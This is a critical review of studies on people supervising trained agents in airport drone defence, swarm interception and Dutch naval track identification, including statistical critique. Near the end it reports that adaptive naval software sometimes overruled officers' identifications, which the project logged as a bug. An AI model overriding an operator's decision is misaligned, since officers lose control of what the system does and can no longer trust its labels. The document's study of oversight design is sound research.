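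4. She can add more waypoints, or delete one if she has misjudged the intruder's path.
5. When the drone has no waypoints left, the trained agent takes control again.

Suppose the operator places a waypoint 300 metres ahead of the intruder on its route. At top speed, the intruder will reach it in 30 seconds. A defender 250 metres from the waypoint needs 25 seconds, so it arrives with 5 seconds to spare. But if the operator spends 8 seconds deciding and clicking, the defender arrives after 33 seconds, when the intruder is already 30 metres past the waypoint and out of reach unless it turns.

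The priority rule doesn't depend on who is right. The agent can't refuse a bad waypoint or warn her about it.

Handing the drone back can also cause trouble. In the example, the defender that arrives 5 seconds early returns to its agent's control while the intruder is still 50 metres away. The agent's 12 inputs include nothing about the waypoint or the reason for it, and the agent follows the same policy that the operator has just overruled. The drone might intercept from its new position or turn back towards its old course. To be sure of keeping control, the operator would have to place another waypoint further on.

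The platform's design has three layers: drone agents that fly, control agents that assign targets to them, and command agents that mark areas of interest for the control agents. The experiment used only the drone layer, since the agents learned to turn and the participants set waypoints for individual drones. There was only one intruder, so there were no targets to divide among the drones. Telling a group of drones which of ten intruders to pursue would be a very different job for an operator, and the results of this study may not apply to it.

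### Full control and policy correction

Islam and colleagues recruited participants through mailing lists for computing students and partner organisations. Most knew about AI and video games, but 80% had no familiarity with drone control or defence. They watched instruction videos and then played two rounds of 30 to 40 episodes with the same interface. Full control always came first and policy correction second, so everyone had practised before correcting an agent. That practice could matter, because El Moujtahid and colleagues write that the simulation takes time to learn and that they planned to add a practice period.

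Under full control, the participant directs all five defending drones without help from a trained agent. Giving each drone one waypoint takes at least ten clicks, and the participant has to revise the plan if the intruder turns. In recordings, two participants sent drones to different parts of the map and took longer to catch the intruder than the trained agent did.

Under policy correction, trained agents fly all five drones and the participant steps in when she thinks she needs to. She can win an episode without touching the mouse, and a correction takes two clicks. This is close to management by exception, except that the agents act without announcing a decision or waiting for a veto. Participants rated correction as less demanding than full control.

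Correcting a trained agent requires a kind of judgement that full control does not. When the participant directs the drones herself, the map shows her waypoints as grey circles. A trained agent sets no waypoints, so she has to guess what it will do from how the drone moves. A defending drone that turns away from the intruder may be making a mistake or may be about to cut the intruder off. If she waits to find out, she may be too late to help, but if she steps in at once, she may ruin a good interception.

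In both rounds, participants could pause the simulation or run it at normal, double or five times normal speed. Unlike operators at a real airport, they could therefore partly control the time pressure they faced.

The corrected episodes then became demonstrations for a new agent. These demonstrations appear to be recordings of whole episodes, in which case the new agent learned from the old agent's uncorrected turns as well as from the person's waypoints. If a participant never intervened, the "corrected" episode was just a recording of the old agent winning. Islam and colleagues do not report how often participants intervened, so it is hard to tell how much of what the new agent learned came from people.

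## Airport drone defence: which arrangement stopped more intruders

The trained agents stopped more intruders than people did, and the agent that learned from human corrections stopped the most. But that agent flew on its own in the test, so its score doesn't measure how well a person and an agent defend the airport together.

The preprint of *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* gives these success rates:

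| Who controls the defenders | Simple scenario | Complex scenario |
|---|---|---|
| People, directing all five drones | 62% | 64% |
| A hand-written rule | 60% | 53% |
| An agent that taught itself | about 90% after 3,500 training episodes | 80% after 3,500 |
| An agent that also learned from 2,500 agent demonstrations | over 90% after 1,600 | no result |
| An agent that also learned from 500 human-corrected episodes | no result | over 80% within 1,000 |

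The rule steers each defender to reduce its distance to the intruder, either by heading it off or by following it. Following is a poor tactic because no defender can fly faster than the intruder, so the rule is a fairly weak baseline. In the simple scenario, people barely did better than the rule.

When the intruder's route became unpredictable, the self-taught agent lost about 10 points and the rule lost 7, while people's scores rose by only 2. Islam and colleagues suggest that people had improved with practice. That may be right, but the rise could easily be chance, since people's scores in the simple scenario had a standard deviation of 17 points. People may also never have relied on the fixed route, whereas an agent that trains on the same three waypoints thousands of times can memorise them.

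The human scores are weak evidence of what a trained operator could do. Most participants were new to drone control, and a round of 30 to 40 episodes is about a hundredth of the self-taught agent's practice. But being able to pause the simulation probably raised their scores.

### What human help in training added

In the simple scenario, demonstrations made learning faster but did not clearly make the final agent better. The agent given 2,500 agent demonstrations passed 90% in less than half as many episodes as the self-taught agent, but according to the preprint both ended at around 90%. Replacing 500 of the agent demonstrations with human ones made no significant difference. Using 5,000 agent demonstrations worked better than using 2,500, and 10,000 worked better still.

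In the complex scenario, the researchers gave each agent 500 demonstrations of one kind, either from people in full control, from a trained agent, or from people correcting a trained agent. The agent given the corrected episodes learned fastest. How much faster is uncertain, because the preprint gives both 3,500 and "5,000 or more" as the number of episodes the self-taught agent needed to reach 80%.

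Either way, the comparison leaves out some of the training, because people can only correct an agent that already exists. If that first agent needed 3,500 episodes, the new one needed at least 5,000 in total, counting the original 3,500, at least 500 that people corrected, and another 1,000. That is no saving. The corrections' effect on the final score is more interesting. They also took little human time, since 11 people spending 30 to 40 minutes each comes to between five and a half and seven and a half hours.

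The preprint puts the final improvement over the self-taught agent at 10%. Islam's 2024 thesis, also called *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning*, repeats that figure in the text but has a table in which the improvement is twice as large. The researchers trained each kind of agent five times, from different random starting points, and these are the averages for the complex scenario:

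| Demonstrations | Final success rate (standard deviation) | Area under the learning curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% (9.8) | 0.69 |
| 500 from people in full control | 83.8% (2.2) | 0.74 |
| 500 from a trained agent | 86.2% (9.0) | 0.75 |
| 500 from people correcting a trained agent | 95.3% (3.5) | 0.85 |

The area under the learning curve is larger when an agent reaches high scores early.

The first row may be wrong, because Islam gives exactly the same final score and standard deviation for the self-taught agent in the simple scenario, where its score in the text is about 90%. At least one of the two entries is probably a copying error. Corrections added 21 points if the 74.2% is right for the complex scenario, or about 15 if the 80% in the text is closer.

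Comparing the last two rows comes closest to isolating what people contributed. Both agents learned from 500 winning episodes in which a trained agent flew the drones, and the main difference is that people could intervene in one set. The agent that learned from the episodes with human corrections finished 9 points higher.

The preprint's p-values greatly overstate the evidence for those 9 points, because the researchers must have counted many checkpoints from the same few training runs as if they were independent. They used the Mann-Whitney test, which compares every result in one group with every result in the other and counts how often each group's result is higher. Five training runs per group make 25 pairs, so the test statistic can't exceed 25, but the preprint has values as high as 5,754.5.

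In the thesis, Islam repeats the tests with one final score per training run, and corrections still have an advantage. All five agents trained on corrected episodes scored higher than all five self-taught agents and all five trained on ordinary human demonstrations (p = .011 in both cases). They also scored higher in 23 of the 25 pairings with agents trained on agent demonstrations (p = .036), which is decent but not overwhelming evidence, since this is one of 18 tests in the same table. Unlike in the preprint, agents trained on ordinary human demonstrations do not end significantly higher than self-taught ones (p = .673), although they still learn faster.

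### Why corrections may have helped

Islam and colleagues think that corrected episodes taught more because they were more varied. They recorded where the drones flew in 500 winning episodes of each kind. The corrected episodes covered 4,116 more distinct points than the agent's own episodes and 2,761 more than episodes with people in full control. People and agents tended to use different parts of the airspace, and the corrected episodes included both.

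They also compared the *entropy* of the episodes. In its usual form, entropy measures how evenly something is spread over the possibilities:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of time that the drones spend in area $i$. On a map with only four areas, drones that never left one area would have an entropy of 0, drones that spent 70% of their time in one and 10% in each of the others would have 1.36, and drones that divided their time equally would have 2. In the preprint, the entropy of the corrected episodes was over 10% higher than that of either other kind. In the thesis, the figure is over 20%, with no explanation for the change.

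Variety is a plausible explanation, because an agent can only learn what a turn is worth in situations like those it has met, but the researchers' results don't fit it very well. By their count, people in full control covered 1,355 more points than the trained agent did. If coverage were what mattered, human demonstrations should have produced a better agent than agent demonstrations, but they produced a slightly worse one (83.8% against 86.2%, a difference that could be chance). Coverage also rises when episodes last longer, and a drone that wanders around before catching the intruder visits many points without showing how to defend an airport.

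Another explanation is that corrections supply examples of how to win from positions where the agent normally loses. The researchers kept only episodes that the defenders won, so they dropped an episode if the agent lost from such a position on its own, but kept it if a person's corrections led to a win. These corrections would also take drones to places where the agent seldom goes, so the higher coverage could be a side effect.

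One could test which of the two explanations is right by training an agent on corrected episodes that cover no wider a range of situations than the agent's own episodes. If it still reached about 95%, wider coverage would not be the reason.

### Whether collaboration beat people and agents

The experiment doesn't show synergy, meaning that a mixed team does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Most readers would think it does from the claim in the preprint's abstract that "human-AI collaboration outperforms human-controlled and fully autonomous AI agents".

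After every 100 training episodes, the researchers ran 30 test episodes in which the agents followed their learned policy without human correction. The corrected agent's score and the self-taught agent's score are therefore both AI-only scores, and the two agents differ in how they were trained. Neither the preprint nor the thesis reports a success rate for a person correcting the agents during an attack.

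Islam and colleagues write that participants performed much better when correcting agents than when controlling all the drones. Their evidence is the NASA-TLX performance scale, on which participants rated their own success. The participants may well have been right. The self-taught agents stopped 80% of intruders and people stopped 64%, so a participant with trained agents would probably have won more often than when she controlled all the drones, even if none of her corrections helped.

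The team's missing success rate should have been easy to calculate. The researchers collected 500 winning episodes with corrections and could have divided 500 by the total number of episodes people played to get them. The rate would be 91% if people played 550 episodes, but 77% if they played 650, which is worse than the self-taught agent alone.

The quality of the agent trained on the live team's episodes doesn't show that the team itself did well, because the training data leave out its defeats. Suppose the agent alone would win 80 of 100 episodes. The person rescues 10 of the 20 it would lose but ruins 12 of the 80 it would win, so the live team wins 78, slightly fewer than the agent alone. Before training the new agent, the researchers discard the defeats, which nobody can do in a real attack. They keep all 10 of her rescues and none of the 12 episodes she ruined, so the new agent learns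 from her good corrections without most of the bad ones. This could be how people who win 64% of the time can help to train an agent that wins 95%.

In this simulator, about 500 training episodes with human corrections produced a better autonomous agent than the same number without them. That is useful to people who train such agents, but the experiment did not measure how much a human operator adds on duty.

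A better agent is harder for an operator to improve on. If the agent alone stops 95 of 100 intruders, she could stop all 5 that it misses and still make the team worse by letting through 6 of the other 95. If training gives the agent most of what people know about intercepting drones, the remaining reasons to keep a person on duty are those the simulator leaves out, such as recognising a police drone.

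### One intruder and perfect communication

Islam and colleagues name two limitations themselves: the defenders faced a single enemy, and they had "full and free communication".

Testing with only one intruder matters a lot for these agents because none of them can see its teammates. If all five defenders chase a single intruder, this does no harm and may even help. With five intruders, they could all chase the same one and leave four free. A person who sees the whole map could prevent this, so a single-intruder test may underestimate how much live corrections help. It may also overestimate this, since a person watching one intruder has plenty of time to think.

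Perfect communication probably favours live correction, because the operator's waypoint reaches the drone at once. A delay would make her corrections late, and a jammed link would block them. A drone that carries its own policy could keep flying, although it would still need to know where the intruder is.

In the thesis, Islam adds that so few participants may not represent the range of strategies people use. Of the 30 people who agreed to take part, 11 finished, and they may have been the ones who enjoyed the game or were good at it. The researchers used non-experts partly because they wanted a method that works when experts are scarce. Experts might give better corrections, but they would also raise the human-only score, so it isn't obvious which comparison would change more.

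Islam also warns that operators may come to rely on the AI too much and pay less attention. The experiment couldn't have revealed much of this, because the rounds were short and every episode included an attack.

### Ranking targets in a swarm attack

When many drones attack at once, the defenders also have to decide which to stop first. Palmas (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, trained an agent to make only this decision. In the simulation, fifty drones fly at an area containing three zones, worth 2, 5 and 10 points, and four ground-based weapons defend the zones. Each weapon needs time to turn towards a target and half a second to recharge after firing, so the defenders can't stop every drone.

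The agent picks a target for each weapon at every time step, which lasts a tenth of a second. Its information is noisy. For example, the sensors correctly classify a drone with a medium explosive charge only 40% of the time. The agent loses reward when a drone hits a zone, in proportion to the drone's explosive power multiplied by the zone's value, and gains none for shooting a drone down. It therefore has to learn which drones to let through when it can't stop them all. Training took 80 million steps.

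Palmas compared this agent with a hand-written rule over 500 simulated attacks:

| Average over 500 attacks | Hand-written rule | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Damage, as a share of the maximum | 52.1% | 40.7% |
| Time that weapons were locked on a target | 53.3% | 66.8% |
| Weapon use | 55.0% | 63.3% |

The agent reduced damage by 11.4 points, or 22%, compared with the rule. This is a sizeable improvement, but two fifths of the possible damage still occurred. The drones followed paths set in advance, so they never reacted to the defence. Palmas leaves decoys and coordinated attacks for future work.

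The rule may have been easier to beat than it sounds. It is supposed to favour drones that are powerful and close to valuable zones, and it gives each drone $i$ a score, where a lower score means more urgent:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{e_i}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\frac{d_{ij}}{v_j r_j}$$

Here $e_i$ is the drone's explosive power (from 1 to 3), $d_{ij}$ is its distance from zone $j$, and $v_j$ and $r_j$ are that zone's value and radius. Dividing by $v_j$ makes the distance to a valuable zone count for less, so the score depends mostly on how close the drone is to the least valuable zone. With the zones that Palmas used, a drone with a small charge scores about 0.9 directly over the zone worth 2 points and about 2.9 over the zone worth 10 points. The rule would shoot at the drone over the 2-point zone first. If Palmas's program follows the printed formula, some of the agent's advantage comes from being compared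 with a rule that protects the wrong zone.

Palmas intends the agent to give an operator a ranked list of targets, which the operator approves or changes in real time. But no operator took part in the experiment. The simulated weapons followed the agent's choices directly, so the results compare one program with another, and the 22% does not measure how well a person would do with the list.

That role seems impractical as described, because the fastest drones fly at 30 metres a second and can reach the nearest zone's centre in a little over four seconds. If an operator took two seconds to approve a list, the list would be 20 time steps old and those drones would have moved 60 metres. It seems more realistic for the operator to decide beforehand how much each zone is worth, or to veto particular targets while the agent handles the rest. Palmas has released the simulator's code, so other researchers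 could put a person in either role and measure the difference.

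## Airport drone defence: the workload of correcting and of controlling

Participants in the airport study rated correcting trained agents as less demanding than directing all five drones themselves. Thirty people agreed to take part, and the ratings come from the 11 who both supplied demonstrations and completed the survey.

Each participant filled in a NASA-TLX questionnaire twice, first after directing all the drones and again after correcting trained agents. Each round had 30 to 40 episodes and took 30 to 40 minutes.

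It is not entirely clear who these people were. The preprint of *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* gives an average age of 26.02, a standard deviation of 6.42 and a range from 18 to 50. But in a group of 11 with that average and standard deviation, nobody could be older than 46. The figures must therefore describe a larger group, and so may the finding that 80% were unfamiliar with drone control or defence.

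### What the ratings show

Islam and colleagues compared the two rounds on each scale with the Mann-Whitney test, which they also used for the agents' success rates. Each round has 11 ratings, so pairing every rating from one round with every rating from the other gives 11 × 11 = 121 pairs. For mental demand, $U$ is the number of pairs in which the full-control rating was higher, with a tie counting as half. If the rounds did not differ, $U$ would be around 60.5, half the number of pairs.

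| Scale | $U$ | Effect size | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 113.0 | 0.87 | .0006 |
| Frustration | 109.5 | 0.81 | .0014 |
| Effort | 106.5 | 0.76 | .0026 |
| Performance | 100.0 | 0.65 | .0098 |
| Temporal demand | 91.5 | 0.51 | .043 |
| Physical demand | 69.5 | 0.15 | .57 |

The effect size is the *rank-biserial correlation*, which follows directly from $U$ and the number of ratings in each round:

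$$r = \frac{2U}{n_1 n_2} - 1$$

For mental demand this is 2 × 113 / 121 − 1 = 0.87. The full-control rating was higher in 93% of pairings and lower in 7%, and 0.87 is the difference between those shares before they are rounded.

That is a large effect, but the effect size measures how consistently the ratings differed, not how far apart they were. It would be 1 if everyone rated full control 12 out of 21 and correction 11, and also if everyone rated them 20 and 2.

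The study could easily have missed a moderate difference in physical demand, so its result does not show that the two rounds were equally tiring. With 11 ratings in each round, $U$ has to reach about 91, an effect size of 0.50, before p falls below .05. However, participants only used a mouse in both rounds, so there is little reason to expect a large difference.

### Whether the tests hold up

If correcting made no difference to any of the six scales and the scales were independent, at least one of the six tests would still give a p-value below .05 about 26% of the time. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides .05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of .0083. The p-values for mental demand, frustration and effort are below that threshold. The p-value for performance is just above it, and the one for temporal demand is well above it.

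Holm's method guards against the same error but relaxes the threshold after each test that passes. Performance also passes under this method, but temporal demand still fails. This matters when citing the study, because the abstract lists lower temporal demand as a finding but omits frustration, for which the evidence is much better.

The Mann-Whitney test is also wrong for this study because it assumes that the two sets of ratings come from different people, and the same 11 people supplied both. A paired test, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, would measure how each person's rating changed.

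Ignoring which scores came from the same participant usually hides real differences. Suppose one participant tends to mark everything around 15 and another around 5, and both give scores 2 points lower when correcting. A paired test uses each participant's change, which is a 2-point drop in both cases. The Mann-Whitney test instead compares 15 and 5 as one group with 13 and 3 as the other, and these overlap almost completely. A paired test might therefore have given stronger results on some scales.

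The signed-rank test could not have given p = .0006, however, because its smallest exact p-value with 11 people is 2 / 2¹¹, or about .001. That value requires all 11 to change in the same direction, and it would still pass the stricter threshold.

The published $U$ also means that at least 7 of the 11 participants must have rated mental demand lower when correcting. If five people's ratings had stayed the same or risen, they alone would have produced at least 12.5 pairings in the wrong direction, and there were only 8. The drop in mental demand is therefore unlikely to be a statistical artefact.

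### A questionnaire about the previous round

A bigger problem is that Islam and colleagues reworded each standard question as a comparison. For example, participants rated how mentally demanding the task was "compared to the previous round" on a slider from "very low" to "very high".

After the first round, participants had no previous round for comparison, so they could only rate the task in itself or compare it with something of their own choosing. After the second, they could take the question literally and compare the two rounds. A participant who found both rounds equally demanding might mark 16 out of 21 after the first and then 11, the middle of the slider, after the second to mean "the same". Her ratings would show a 5-point drop in workload that she had not experienced.

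The physical demand ratings are some evidence that participants did not often mark the middle of the scale to mean "the same" as in the first round. Most people would probably rate clicking a mouse near the bottom of the scale, so marking the middle in the second round would have made physical demand appear to rise, and it did not. Participants may have ignored the last few words of each question. The original wording would still have been safer, and Hart's complaint about researchers who alter the scales but keep the name applies here.

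On the standard performance scale, a low number means success. In this study a high number should mean success, because the question is how successful the participant was and the appendix describes every slider as running from "very low" to "very high". $U$ is above 60.5 on all six scales. If it counts the same thing on each, participants gave higher performance ratings under full control, which would mean they felt more successful when directing the drones by hand.

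Islam and colleagues report the opposite. They may have reversed the scores before the test, or used the standard labels for this one slider. The trained agents had a higher success rate, so participants probably did feel more successful when correcting them, but the published wording and statistics are not enough to confirm it.

The wording of the frustration question is unknown. The appendix announces six questions but prints five, and frustration is the missing one.

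### Practice, fatigue and who stayed

Participants always did the full-control round first, so by the second round they had spent at least half an hour learning the map, the controls and how intruders approach. Almost any task in the same simulator would probably have felt easier by then.

Other effects of the order could have had the opposite result, raising workload ratings in the second round. People may have been tired by then. The harder round also came first, so it may have left a "workload residue" like the one in the online swarm experiments. Practice seems likely to have influenced newcomers more, but the study did not measure it.

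Some participants may have used the simulator before. For the 2023 workshop paper, Islam and colleagues had collected 250 full-control episodes in the simple scenario from seven people (researchers, software engineers and graduate students). Any of the seven who returned for the full study would have had less left to learn, so practice would explain less of the drop in their ratings.

The 19 people who agreed to take part but did not finish could also have affected the result. If some quit because directing five drones was exhausting, those who stayed found it easier than most people would, and the study understates the difference. If they quit because watching the agents was dull, the bias would be harder to predict.

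### What participants did while correcting

Unsurprisingly, people find it easier to stand by while software flies five drones than to fly all five themselves. Designers of real systems would find it more useful to know how demanding the remaining work is and how much of it is watching.

By a rough estimate, most of the work of correcting the agents was watching them. The trained agents failed in between 10% and 20% of episodes, or about 4 to 7 episodes in a round of 35. A participant who stepped in only when the agents were about to lose would have made a correction once every five to nine minutes. At two clicks per correction, she would have clicked at most 14 times in the round, compared with at least 350 times when she had to give all five drones a waypoint in every episode.

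She may have intervened much more often than that, because she couldn't know which episodes the agents would lose. Neither the preprint nor Islam's thesis gives the number of interventions, but the researchers could probably still count them, because the platform stored the episodes in a database.

Without that number, a low rating is ambiguous. A participant might mark 5 for mental demand because she followed every interception closely and found it easy, or because she had stopped paying attention. If operators rely on the agents too much, as Islam fears, their workload ratings could fall for that reason alone.

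The study also lacks a round in which people watched the agents and could not intervene. Such a round would show how much of the workload came from watching and how much from deciding when to step in and where to put the waypoint. A better interface for corrections would save the operator little effort if watching alone scored nearly as high on workload as correcting, but it would be a good first improvement if watching scored much lower.

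No one corrected agents for hours at a time, either. The workload could fall over a long watch because little happens, or rise because staying alert through a quiet period is tiring.

Every episode had one intruder, although the simulator lets the experimenter choose the number. With five intruders, a person correcting the agents would have to judge five interceptions at once. This would probably increase the workload both for her and for a person directing every drone by hand, so the advantage of correction could shrink or grow.

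The preprint also claims that better decisions by the agents reduce the operator's workload, but this comparison cannot test that, because participants either corrected trained agents or had no agent. A test would need some participants to correct a weak agent, perhaps one that wins 60% of episodes, and others to correct a strong one. A weak agent could even be more work than none, since the operator has to guess what both the agent and the intruder will do.

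Judging by the ratings, correcting trained agents is probably less mentally demanding, less effortful and less frustrating than directing five drones, for people with little training who face one intruder at a time for half an hour. Some of the measured drop may come from practice or from the wording of the questions. It remains unclear how heavy the burden of oversight is in absolute terms, because NASA-TLX has no agreed threshold for overload and the comparison task was hard.

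### An experiment that would separate the causes

A better experiment would have three conditions: full control, correction, and watching without being able to intervene. Each person would do all three, and 36 participants would balance the order, with six people in each of the six possible orders. This sample would also give a paired test roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two conditions, before any correction for multiple tests.

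In Islam and colleagues' study, every participant started with full control. Balancing the order would have removed the effect of practice from the average. Suppose there are two conditions, correction lowers mental demand by 5 points, and practice lowers it by 3 in whichever round comes second. People who start with full control rate it at 16 and correction at 8, a difference of 8. People who start with correction rate it at 11 and full control at 13, a difference of 2. The average of the two differences is 5, which is the true effect of correction.

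The questions would use the standard wording and would not refer to an earlier round. Everyone would play at the same speed and without pausing, so that all faced the same time pressure.

In the watching condition, participants could press a key whenever they thought the agents were about to fail. The key press would not affect the drones, but it would show whether low workload went together with good attention. The same episodes would also give an AI-only success rate, because nobody interferes with the agents.

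In the correction condition, the software would log when each intervention came, which drone it moved and how long the person kept control. The researchers could then rerun the episode without the correction, from the same starting positions and with the same random radar errors. If the agents lose the rerun of an episode that was won with the correction, the person rescued it. If they win the rerun of an episode that was lost, the correction probably ruined it. Together with the ratings, counts of rescued and ruined episodes would show how much effort people spent on each intruder that the agents would have missed.

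A smaller group could then keep watch for several hours, with only a few attacks at unpredictable times. Having them rate their workload every half hour would show whether it builds up, and the logs would show whether their corrections come later or less often towards the end.

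## Naval command: automation that adjusts to the operator's workload

The trained agents in the airport study flew all five drones throughout the correction round, however busy the participant was. A fixed division of work is less suitable for a warship, where the number of aircraft and vessels to identify can change a lot during a watch. In the 2000s, researchers at TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation, and Delft University of Technology designed adaptive automation for the Royal Netherlands Navy. Their software takes over part of the work when the operator falls behind and gives it back when the situation calms down.

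Many navies were cutting their crews while new technology gave each officer more information, as de Greef and Arciszewski (2007) explain in *A Closed-Loop Adaptive System for Command and Control*. The Dutch navy is still moving towards more autonomous ships with smaller crews, according to Barnhoorn, Rakhorst-Oudendijk and colleagues in *IMMENS*. Because attention also slips when operators have too little to do, the researchers tried to keep workload within a band rather than minimise it.

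### Dividing the work contact by contact

A warship's crew has to classify, identify and monitor every track, including vessels as well as aircraft. In *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, de Greef and Arciszewski (2009) assign these tasks separately for each track, whereas automating a task would normally hand it to the machine for every track at once. The software can then identify an airliner while the officer identifies the unknown jet next to it.

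The officer and the software both form a view of every track, and the system stores the two views separately. The officer's view is the one that counts. The level of automation determines what the software may do when it has a view of its own:

| Level | What the software does | What the officer does |
|---|---|---|
| ADVICE | Shows its view if the officer asks | Identifies the track |
| CONSENT | Alerts the officer when the two views differ | Decides whether to change her identification |
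| VETO | Enters its own identification and tells the officer | Can reverse it |
| SYSTEM | Enters its own identification without telling her | Nothing |

### Deciding when to take over

The system also needs a *trigger*, a rule for when to change the division of work. The simplest trigger is a request from the officer, but an overloaded officer would probably neglect to ask. Heart rate and other bodily signals respond late, and they can show great effort in someone who is coping well. Slower responses to a secondary task work as a trigger in the laboratory, but adding such a task isn't practical on a real watch.

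De Greef and Arciszewski chose a hybrid trigger, which combines two kinds of evidence. One is how well the officer is keeping up. The software counts the tracks on which the two views differ and measures how long she takes to respond to alerts. The other is how much work the situation contains, which the software estimates from the total number of tracks and the number that are unknown, suspect or hostile. (In the naval eye-tracking experiment, de Greef and colleagues raised students' workload by increasing much the same two things.)

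Response times alone would make a poor trigger for the automation, as the 2007 paper shows with data from a warfare officer. He took 32.9 seconds on average to acknowledge an alert, with a standard error of 3 seconds, so the software would step in when he took longer than 35.9 seconds. In one scenario of about 25 minutes, he received only 21 alerts. More than seven minutes passed without any, and then the last five came within eight seconds. During the long gap, the software would have had no response times from which to judge how he was coping.

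The threshold is also too strict because it is based on the standard error, which measures how precisely the average is known, not how much single responses vary. If the 3 seconds came from 60 responses, their standard deviation would be about 23 seconds, and a response of 36 seconds would be ordinary. In the scenario with 21 alerts, 7 of the responses were above the threshold, even though the researchers had included that scenario when they calculated the threshold.

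Counting tracks lets the software predict the officer's workload. It can use the speed and heading of tracks outside her sector to estimate how many will enter in the next few minutes, and act before she falls behind.

Suppose an officer has ten minutes to identify 30 new tracks. Of these, 24 are easy, such as airliners in an air lane, and take 15 seconds each. The other 6 are ambiguous and take 50 seconds each. That is 660 seconds of work, or 110% of the time available. In the model behind the trigger, people should be occupied for at most 70 to 80% of the time. Alerts pile up, her responses slow down, and the software moves the easy tracks from CONSENT to VETO. If she now glances at each easy track for 3 seconds, her work falls to 372 seconds, or 62% of the time, and she spends most of it on the ambiguous tracks.

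De Greef and Arciszewski call this *global aiding*, because it relieves the officer of a whole class of work. They also provide *local aiding* for a single track that she has missed. Suppose an unidentified aircraft flying at 300 knots comes within 20 nautical miles while she is focused on something else. It is four minutes away, so the software deals with that one track even if her workload is normal.

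Giving the software the easy tracks is risky because a hostile aircraft that imitates an airliner would end up in the group that the officer has mostly stopped checking. The division therefore depends on how accurately the software identifies easy tracks.

### The experiment with eight officers

Four warfare officers and four of their assistants tested the design at a prototype workstation with four touch screens, connected to a simulated ship. They had to identify everything around the ship and defend the ship, while also steering it and directing a helicopter. Experimenters played the rest of the crew. The officers spent one day learning the system and the next on the trials.

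The four scenarios lasted about 20 minutes each and were all meant to be demanding. Two involved fairly traditional air and surface warfare. The other two involved a search for smugglers among civilian traffic and a possible terrorist attack. Every 80 seconds the officers rated their workload from 1 (bored) to 5 (overloaded). The researchers counted a missed rating as a 5.

Neerincx (2009), who worked on the project, writes in his lecture slides *Intelligent User Experience Engineering* that the automation stayed at CONSENT throughout one condition and adapted in the other. The experiment therefore compared adaptive automation with fixed automation, not with full autonomy, so it cannot show synergy.

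*Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* (De Greef, Arciszewski and Neerincx, 2010) reports the main result, an "efficiency effect" of 60% overall and 65% in the asymmetrical scenarios, which must be the ones with smugglers. The abstract does not define efficiency, but Neerincx generally uses the word for the resources a task requires, such as time or mental effort. His slides show that officers' workload did not change, but they identified tracks faster (p = .0017), including hostile ones (p = .044). The 60% is therefore most likely a gain in identification time.

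Even then, it could mean either a 60% cut in time or a 60% increase in speed. If identification took 150 seconds without adaptation, the cut in time would bring it down to 60 seconds, and the increase in speed to about 94.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the officers, because the software identifies tracks almost instantly. If the officers took 150 seconds per track in both conditions and the adaptive software identified 60% of the tracks, the average would fall from 150 seconds to about 60 without anybody working faster. This would still be useful on a real ship, since Neerincx reports that identifications were just as correct, but the gain would come from delegating tracks to the software rather than from well-timed help.

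To test whether the timing matters, the researchers would have needed a third condition in which the software took over the same number of tracks, but at times unrelated to the officer's workload. A fixed setting that always left airliners to the software might have done just as well.

Neerincx also mentions that the software sometimes overruled officers who had already made a decision. He lists this as an implementation bug, and the 2010 abstract reports no negative side effects. In air defence, such overruling would be a serious fault, because an officer who has just marked an aircraft as friendly needs to know that the software won't change the label.

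### Why the workload ratings did not move

Although adaptive automation is supposed to reduce overload, the officers identified tracks faster with it but rated their workload the same. De Greef and Arciszewski offer an explanation based on the runs without adaptation. In those runs, officers responded more slowly and left more tracks waiting in the smuggling scenarios, which had more ambiguous tracks than the traditional ones, but they did not rate their workload significantly higher (p = .31).

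The researchers think the officers kept their effort comfortable by doing less of the work. They concentrated on a smaller area around the ship and accepted the risk of leaving distant tracks unidentified. This is sensible for people used to eight-hour watches. One officer admitted that "his workload should have been five for much of the time", because he had not finished everything.

If that is right, adaptive automation may have increased how much work got done without changing the effort it took. A trigger based only on how loaded people feel would then miss an officer who copes by ignoring half the screen. De Greef and Arciszewski recommend always including some measure of performance.

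However, performance measures can also mislead. In the smuggling scenarios, the warfare officers left more alerts waiting than their assistants did. Officers are trained to concentrate on possible threats and leave the easy tracks to the assistant, but here they worked without one. A trigger based on unanswered alerts could wrongly register this as overload, so it would have to account for the operator's job as well as the number of tracks.

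*Dynamische Adaptierung der Mensch-Maschine-Interaktion auf der Basis mentaler Zustände* (dynamic adaptation of human-machine interaction based on mental states; Fuchs, 2023) describes a later German project, in which software for a simulated anti-air warfare task chose what kind of help to give as well as when to give it. The software used physiological signals and the operator's actions to match the support to the problem, such as high workload or misdirected attention. When Fuchs tested the forms of support one at a time, participants liked them but rarely performed better. With the complete system, people completed 17% more tasks correctly, had 24% fewer lapses in performance, and spent shorter periods under critically high workload. The workload finding is weaker evidence than the other two because it seems to rest on the software's own diagnosis of workload, which also triggered the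 support.

### The cost of switching

Reassigning tasks between the operator and the automation can itself create work, because the operator has to notice the change, find out which tracks are now hers and catch up on what has happened to them. Rowan (2023) studied this in a dissertation at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*.

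Rowan ran three studies, each with 40 participants, using the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a NASA simulation in which one person does several simple cockpit tasks at once. The first study compared novices with experienced participants at low and high workload. Rowan also built computer models that forecast a person's workload from the tasks they are doing at each moment, and checked the forecasts against participants' ratings and objective measures. Workload stayed raised for a while after a task switched between manual and automatic control, so Rowan concludes that workload models and the design of adaptive systems must account for the switch itself.

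This is a serious objection to adaptive automation, because the software takes over when the operator is busiest and the takeover adds to her load. Switching can still be worthwhile if the new arrangement lasts long enough. In the example with 30 tracks, moving the easy ones to VETO saved 288 seconds of work over ten minutes, or about 29 seconds a minute. If each change of control adds 45 seconds of work, moving the tracks to VETO and back adds 90 seconds, so the new arrangement has to last a little over three minutes before the operator saves any time.

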